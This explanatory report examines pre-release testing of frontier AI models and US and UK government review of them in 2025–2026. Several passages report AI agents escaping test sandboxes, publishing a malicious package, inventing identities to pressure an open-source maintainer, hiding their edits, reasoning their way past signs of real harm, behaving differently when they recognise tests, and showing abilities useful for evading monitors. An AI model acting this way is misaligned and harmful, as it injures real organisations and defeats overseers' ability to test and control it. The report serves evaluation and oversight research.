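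Changing the model can also affect the safeguards around it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations while it writes and pause the output if the activations suggest harmful content is coming. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. An evaluator who tests an earlier checkpoint with the classifier trained for it can't be sure the launched model and its classifier will behave the same way.

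### When a model recognises the test

Even if evaluators get the same version as customers, a model that recognises the test may behave differently than in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic still considered the effect a problem. If tests remind the model to behave well and ordinary work doesn't, the tests will make it look safer than it is.

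Evaluators could throw out the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* points out that this works only if the model always writes its suspicion down. Anthropic compared the model's internals at different points in training and found that signs of recognising tests had grown stronger. However, Sonnet 4.5 behaved more consistently across simulated users and situations than earlier models, which made Anthropic somewhat more confident that its tests reflected real use.

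More recent models show mixed results:

- Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion of tests much more often than earlier models. Its internals seem largely able to tell tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.
- Apollo Research found its highest rate of test recognition to date in Meta's Muse Spark, in May 2026.
- GPT-5.6 Sol voiced suspicion in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, against 43 percent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo cautioned that the model may be noticing tests less often or just mentioning them less often.

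The 43 percent is hard to reconcile with the 22.1 percent that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. These rates may depend heavily on the checkpoint and the method, so comparing them across system cards is risky.

Tests also involve far fewer requests than real use, so they can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a backdoor about once in every million times it writes code. To see whether Sonnet 4.5 could exploit this gap, Anthropic told it how many times it would run and that testers would see 10 percent of the runs. The model had to output a particular word at least once overall but never in a tested run. If it outputs the word at the best possible rate, it has about a 77 percent chance of avoiding the tested runs and a 90 percent chance of using the word in the rest, so the strategy works about 70 percent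 of the time (0.77 × 0.9). None of the models Anthropic tested managed this in simulations of more than 1,000 runs. That was reassuring in 2025, but newer models may be better at it.

Building tests from real conversations can make them harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about being tested or graded in these simulations. OpenAI checked the method by running GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, and the estimated rates of prohibited content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. Outside evaluators can't build these tests on their own because they don't have the conversations.

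### How to narrow the gap

Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both early and late testing if the developer gives them several checkpoints. They can use the first to adapt their tests, then see whether the results change on later ones. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research compared the final one with an earlier one. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming, and now wants outsiders to examine the training process, including intermediate checkpoints, the rewards the model received and how the developer responded to warning signs. An earlier checkpoint might, for example, show deception that later training only taught the model to hide. In May 2026 Apollo also called for deeper white-box access because models can recognise tests.

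Just before launch, the evaluator can do a confirmation run, a short repeat of the most important tests on the final configuration. A few tasks are enough to notice a large jump in ability, but not a small one. To check safeguards, the evaluator should repeat every known attack and then spend some time looking for new ones. OpenAI itself repeated a universal jailbreak that its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak worked on 10 percent of a set of cyber tasks against the original safeguards and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. This confirmed that OpenAI had fixed that attack, but UK AISI was still finding others.

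A confirmation run also needs a working copy of the product. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations an endpoint (a connection to the model) that mirrored the product's behaviour, and they tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. If UK AISI had received a correctly configured version of GPT-5.5 even a few days before launch, it could at least have rerun its own jailbreak.

The developer should also publish what changed after each test. System cards tend to describe the tested version as "near-final" or "representative", and OpenAI wrote that SecureBio's checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed GPT-5.5. Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether a result still applies. System cards would be more useful if they named the checkpoint and listed any later changes to its training, system prompt, tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors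 state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically once an important assumption stops being true. Under that rule, UK AISI would have withdrawn its jailbreak result for GPT-5.5 when OpenAI changed the safeguards, but it could have kept its measurements of the model's abilities.

Evaluators also need to test again after launch. SecureBio planned to rerun its GPT-5.5 tests on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend a new review after every major change, along with automated monitoring for smaller ones. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need to keep access to the version they first tested, even after the developer replaces it. An evaluator who gets a different result can then run the same test on both versions to find out whether the model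 changed.

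## What does government testing before release involve?

UK AISI and CAISI test models much as private evaluators do, and they too have trouble with short testing windows and changing checkpoints. But they can also use secret information to look for new risks. When the UK government founded UK AISI in 2023, it wanted research on the most advanced systems so that new abilities would not take the country by surprise.

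### The agreements

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again after deployment and do other research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name those models, so outsiders can't tell which ones CAISI tested.

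UK AISI also relies on voluntary arrangements. It expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did. The Microsoft partnership covers high-risk abilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, research and staff.

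These agreements don't let either institute stop a release. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides how to respond to a finding. The developer can also refuse to be tested. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### What governments can test that others cannot

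In its first year, UK AISI built tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. AISI says it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. It has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research and whether people can monitor its reasoning. CAISI focuses on national security, including how American models compare with foreign ones. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

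Private evaluators can test most of these subjects too, but governments have an advantage when a test depends on classified knowledge. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps are hardest and whether the model's advice would work. For some weapons and cyber operations, only people with a security clearance know this. The test prompts could also reveal secrets, because they normally go to the developer's servers. CAISI's agreements address this risk by supporting tests in classified environments. Evaluators from across the US government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security experts from different agencies.

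The drawback of classified testing is that the public can't check the results. If the government says that a model gives no serious help with a weapon, outside scientists can't look for mistakes in the questions or the marking. UK AISI has published how its best-known cyber tests work, so outsiders can check those results, but a private company could have built similar tests. Brundage and colleagues want a larger field of private auditors partly so that society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. The strongest case for a government evaluator is therefore limited to classified tests, about which the public will learn least.

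The developer, the institute and other parts of government may all see more than the public does. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary of UK AISI's findings in the system card on launch day, 3 September 2026. On 28 September, UK AISI published its own post about the model's simulated attacks. Until then, customers could read about those tests only in OpenAI's system card.

### Results from 2024 to spring 2026

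The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published accounts of the tests on 19 November and 18 December. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each said it had worked repeatedly with both institutes, which had found weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

UK AISI measured Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities using its cyber ranges and "capture the flag" challenges, where a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that a model may be good at single steps without being able to keep an attack going.

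Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI averaged the results of five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens. The 73 percent figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 90.5 percent, which counts every task the model solved at least once in five attempts.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack on the corporate network, called The Last Ones, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on the industrial range, called Cooling Tower. UK AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

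UK AISI drew much the same limited conclusion as it later drew for GPT-5.5. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so UK AISI planned new ranges with live monitoring and incident response.

UK AISI published figures for the newer checkpoint in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because a gap of at least three in ten attempts would appear about a quarter of the time even if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had solved that range before.

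UK AISI has also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast AI cyber abilities are growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. This raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though UK AISI couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

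### When tests reached real systems

Testing before release is itself risky, because evaluators run a model whose abilities they don't yet know, often with its safeguards off. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

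Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that works with Anthropic. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, so the test machines had internet access even though Claude had been told in its prompt that they had none.

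In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It found setup instructions that told the company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 created the package, put malicious code in it, and published it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

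A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

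The most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. A Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

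Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These figures don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because some agents built on what an earlier agent had done.

| Model | Test | What happened | Had the developer released it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular, January 2026 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | No; the model launched in February |
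| Claude Opus 4.7 | Irregular | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's | Probably not; Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Irregular | Published the malicious package | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Irregular | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped | No |
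| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI, July 2026 | Tried to get malicious code into an open-source project | Yes, to invited partners since June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI, July 2026 | Took two unsanctioned actions in one run | OpenAI launched it that summer, but with the classifiers that UK AISI had turned off |

OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had received internet access by mistake and broken into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

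The public couldn't get either model in the form UK AISI had tested, as the institute stressed, but some companies could get something close to it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 goes to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only program for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into Fable 5. ITPro reported that existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 from the day it was announced in June. UK AISI wrote that its purpose is to find this kind of behaviour before wider deployment, but by late July the partners had already had access to the model for weeks.

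### Carelessness or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably act as its developers intend. Claude had been told that the internet was unavailable, so Claude was arguably reasonable to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real.

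By September Anthropic had changed its mind, after restarting the Mythos 5 run from different points and editing what the model could see. When the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned towards the conclusion that let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

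The operational explanation still accounts for part of what happened. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if Irregular's environments had been sealed. In some runs, UK AISI's prompt wrongly led the agent to treat the task as if it had no legitimate solution, though other runs went wrong even when the agent had the instructions it needed. In October, UK AISI (2026) published its own investigation, which treated alignment failures as one contributor alongside weak security.

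Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. In an exercise of this kind that it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Before each such action by the latter two models, their output correctly described the environment as simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means for real systems.

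### Safer tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them in August under rules set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt:

- Evaluators should run the test in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
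- The model should first try to escape from that environment under close human supervision, and report back if it succeeds.
- Evaluators should confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look outside the rules.
- The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment.
- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

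These rules address mistakes that Anthropic, Irregular and UK AISI made, but they have drawbacks. An evaluator can prepare most of the environment in advance, but it needs the model to do the escape test, so the test takes up part of the access period. Blocking internet access also makes the test less like a real attack. Anthropic will allow internet access in some cases if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

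UK AISI is making similar changes. It is adding live monitoring and finer controls on its networks, and it will no longer grant internet access by default. In July it noticed the problem only because general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where data comes from. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active since 25 July. UK AISI and Anthropic have also asked METR for independent reviews. Anthropic's agreement initially gives METR eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

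UK AISI also used the incident to design a new test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the September launch. It gave Astra a difficult cyber challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach anything real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clear limits removed nearly all of the behaviour, which supports Anthropic's rule about prompts, but at that rate a large test program with many thousands of runs would still produce many violations.

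Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes cited real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. UK AISI warned against relying on that explanation, because models in the earlier incidents had described real systems as simulated before attacking them. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI launched the model.

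It also ran short of time. UK AISI measured how well Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93 percent of samples, up from 48 percent. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor. But UK AISI did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors. (Apollo Research had three days with the same model.)

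Incomplete access may also make it harder for UK AISI to supervise its own tests. The institute intends to monitor cyber evaluations partly by reading the summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI's interface provides. During the Astra tests, up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

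## Who decides which government sees a model first?

Until spring 2026, developers decided which governments could test a new model and in what order. CAISI and UK AISI both relied on voluntary agreements, and a developer could let them test the same model at the same time. That began to change after Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer systems. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the US government to see the models first but not to block their release. By the end of June, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third.

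### The sequence in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the decision.
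2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Section 3 ends with a clause that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

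Press accounts are often unclear about the second step. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), for example, described "30 days of pre-public access". But the 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. If the partners then had the model for three weeks before its public release, the government would be up to 51 days ahead of ordinary customers. The order sets no length for the partner stage and doesn't specify how to count the 30 days if a developer skips that stage and sells to everyone at once.

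The 30 days are also a maximum. A full window would contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about what Charnock and colleagues assume for a proper evaluation. But a developer could give the government three days, not wait for the results, and still comply with the order.

The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, also before release to trusted partners, and had the same clause about licences. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called this off. By one account, this was because the leading chief executives couldn't attend, and by another, because his adviser David Sacks had warned him that reviews could slow American companies down and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. The one other notable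 change it found was that the signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework could also miss risks if major developers declined to join or the review was too short. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

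Section 3 mentions outside researchers only as people with whom agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention independent evaluators or allied governments as testers. They might count as "other trusted partners", who must wait until the US government has finished, or they might fall outside the sequence, in which case the developer could invite them at any time. This ambiguity became important in September, when the White House objected to early British testing.

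CAISI's role also became less clear. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order was assigning CAISI's existing work to a new group. The Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models, but whether CAISI could still publish its findings was uncertain.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

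On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

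At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was minor because several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases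 but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that ordered the suspension because of a weakness in the safeguards. Testing before launch could not settle whether the safeguards were good enough, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a severity scale. It would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique.

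On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, citing a letter seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for organisations the government had accepted.

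Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access, "before broad release", to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This doesn't guarantee that the government will get access before trusted partners do. Government testers will get both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.

### OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6

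OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

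The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release, but it objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

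On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government since about late May, so the government saw it about a month before the partners did. The partners had it at least 12 days before the public. This sequence closely follows the one in the executive order, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework.

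OpenAI's outside evaluators also had early access to GPT-5.6. The White House secured access before customers did, but in this case it did not prevent independent testers from getting early access as well.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies roughly met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington the next day to discuss it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part.

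Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a worry in the industry that companies without a briefing wouldn't join the voluntary framework because secrecy had left them knowing too little about it. Administration officials told the companies at the meeting that they planned to promote the framework at a public event later that month.

GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* did report one detail, that the government planned to review closed models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not open ones that anyone can download. This is a strange choice if the purpose is security, because a developer can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did on 12 June, but can't take back a file that people have already downloaded. An early review would be more useful for an open model of the same ability.

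Tech Policy Press proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can tell what makes a model "covered". At present most of them can't. There is a good reason to keep the benchmark questions classified, since publishing them would help developers train their models to the test. But the government could still publish a rough criterion, such as computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

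The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the administration had still not released it.

The secrecy also limits how much weight outsiders can give a government review. If a developer announces that the US government tested its model, readers don't know what the tests covered, how long they took, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. CAISI's earlier agreements didn't provide for public transparency about testing either, and they didn't cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

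### The dispute over Britain

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

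The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said UK AISI still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. At that stage, the skipped tests could have looked like one company's decision about one model.

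On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

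| Model | US government | UK AISI | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tested safeguards in the weeks before launch | Tested safeguards in the weeks before launch | Fable 5 on general sale and Mythos 5 for partners from 9 June; both withdrawn on 12 June; Mythos 5 back for some US organisations after 26 June, Fable 5 on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Previewed it for about a month | Tested safeguards over several rounds | About 20 companies from 26 June; government cleared a broad launch by 8 July |
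| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Worked with Anthropic on who could have access | No access before release | Approved US organisations from 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Asked to test first | Reportedly no access before release | From 22 September |

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. The second reason has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives whoever holds it a temporary advantage, and each additional holder slightly raises the chance of a leak. If American agencies get the model first, they can look for and repair weaknesses in their own networks.

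But that reasoning doesn't fit these launches very well. Anthropic put Fable 5.1, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, on general sale. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already out when Politico published its story. Holding the models back from UK AISI could have protected American systems only during the weeks before launch, or only from the abilities that Fable 5.1's safeguards block. UK AISI's incident in July might have given Washington another reason for caution, but the official did not mention it to Politico.

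The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their releases, which is consistent with that claim if American testers had finished, or at least started, first. The change in September seems to be that Britain's turn came after the launch.

This can happen even if nobody wants to exclude Britain. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before launch. If the US uses the whole window and UK AISI has to wait its turn, UK AISI gets no time before launch unless the developer postpones it. UK AISI has often had about a week with Anthropic's models, so giving it the same time here would delay the launch by about a week. If both governments test at the same time, there is no delay. The two institutes' agreement on joint testing had made simultaneous testing possible.

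UK AISI mainly lost the chance to influence the safeguards. Ticong notes that the institute's testers had worked with Anthropic's early safeguards and with data from its classifiers, and their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences. The institute could still use Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, but that version blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology work that the institute most wants to measure.

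The timing was particularly bad for Mythos 5.1. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had taken nearly all the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July incident, so the institute knew better than almost anyone what to look for in the next version. Anthropic's own later tests found that Mythos 5.1 still sometimes took severely harmful actions. UK AISI could have run its own version of those tests before the launch. Meanwhile, Anthropic was offering all its Enterprise customers Claude Security, a product that used Mythos 5.1's abilities.

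The public probably loses as well. UK AISI has published detailed accounts of its cyber tests, while the US framework is secret and CAISI may be less able to publish than before. If only the American agencies test a model before launch, customers may not see any government's findings about it.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, described the June order and the export controls as signs that governments were moving decisions about access out of open politics. A country without its own frontier developer depends on those decisions. Britain's institute is well funded and has years of experience, but it still lost its place after a White House office made one request to two companies.

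The White House may have withdrawn the request fairly quickly. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had, and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. On 13 October, Conner still listed it as an unanswered question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Without a published text, the White House could make the same request again.

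### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, believes the United States now in effect has a licensing system. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He says no single step amounts to a licence, but together they have the same effect. Conner argues that companies now treat the government's requests as orders because they saw what it did to Anthropic on 12 June.

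Others reached the same conclusion. When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government had not singled out Anthropic. Sacks had also feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory, which is why he objected to the May draft.

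In July, CNBC reported that lists of early-access partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The text of the order supports both statements.

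Other officials have described it differently. When the export controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He wrote in a letter to the company, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including "deemed" exports, where a foreign national gets controlled technology inside the United States. So for 18 days Anthropic had needed a licence to serve a large share of its users.

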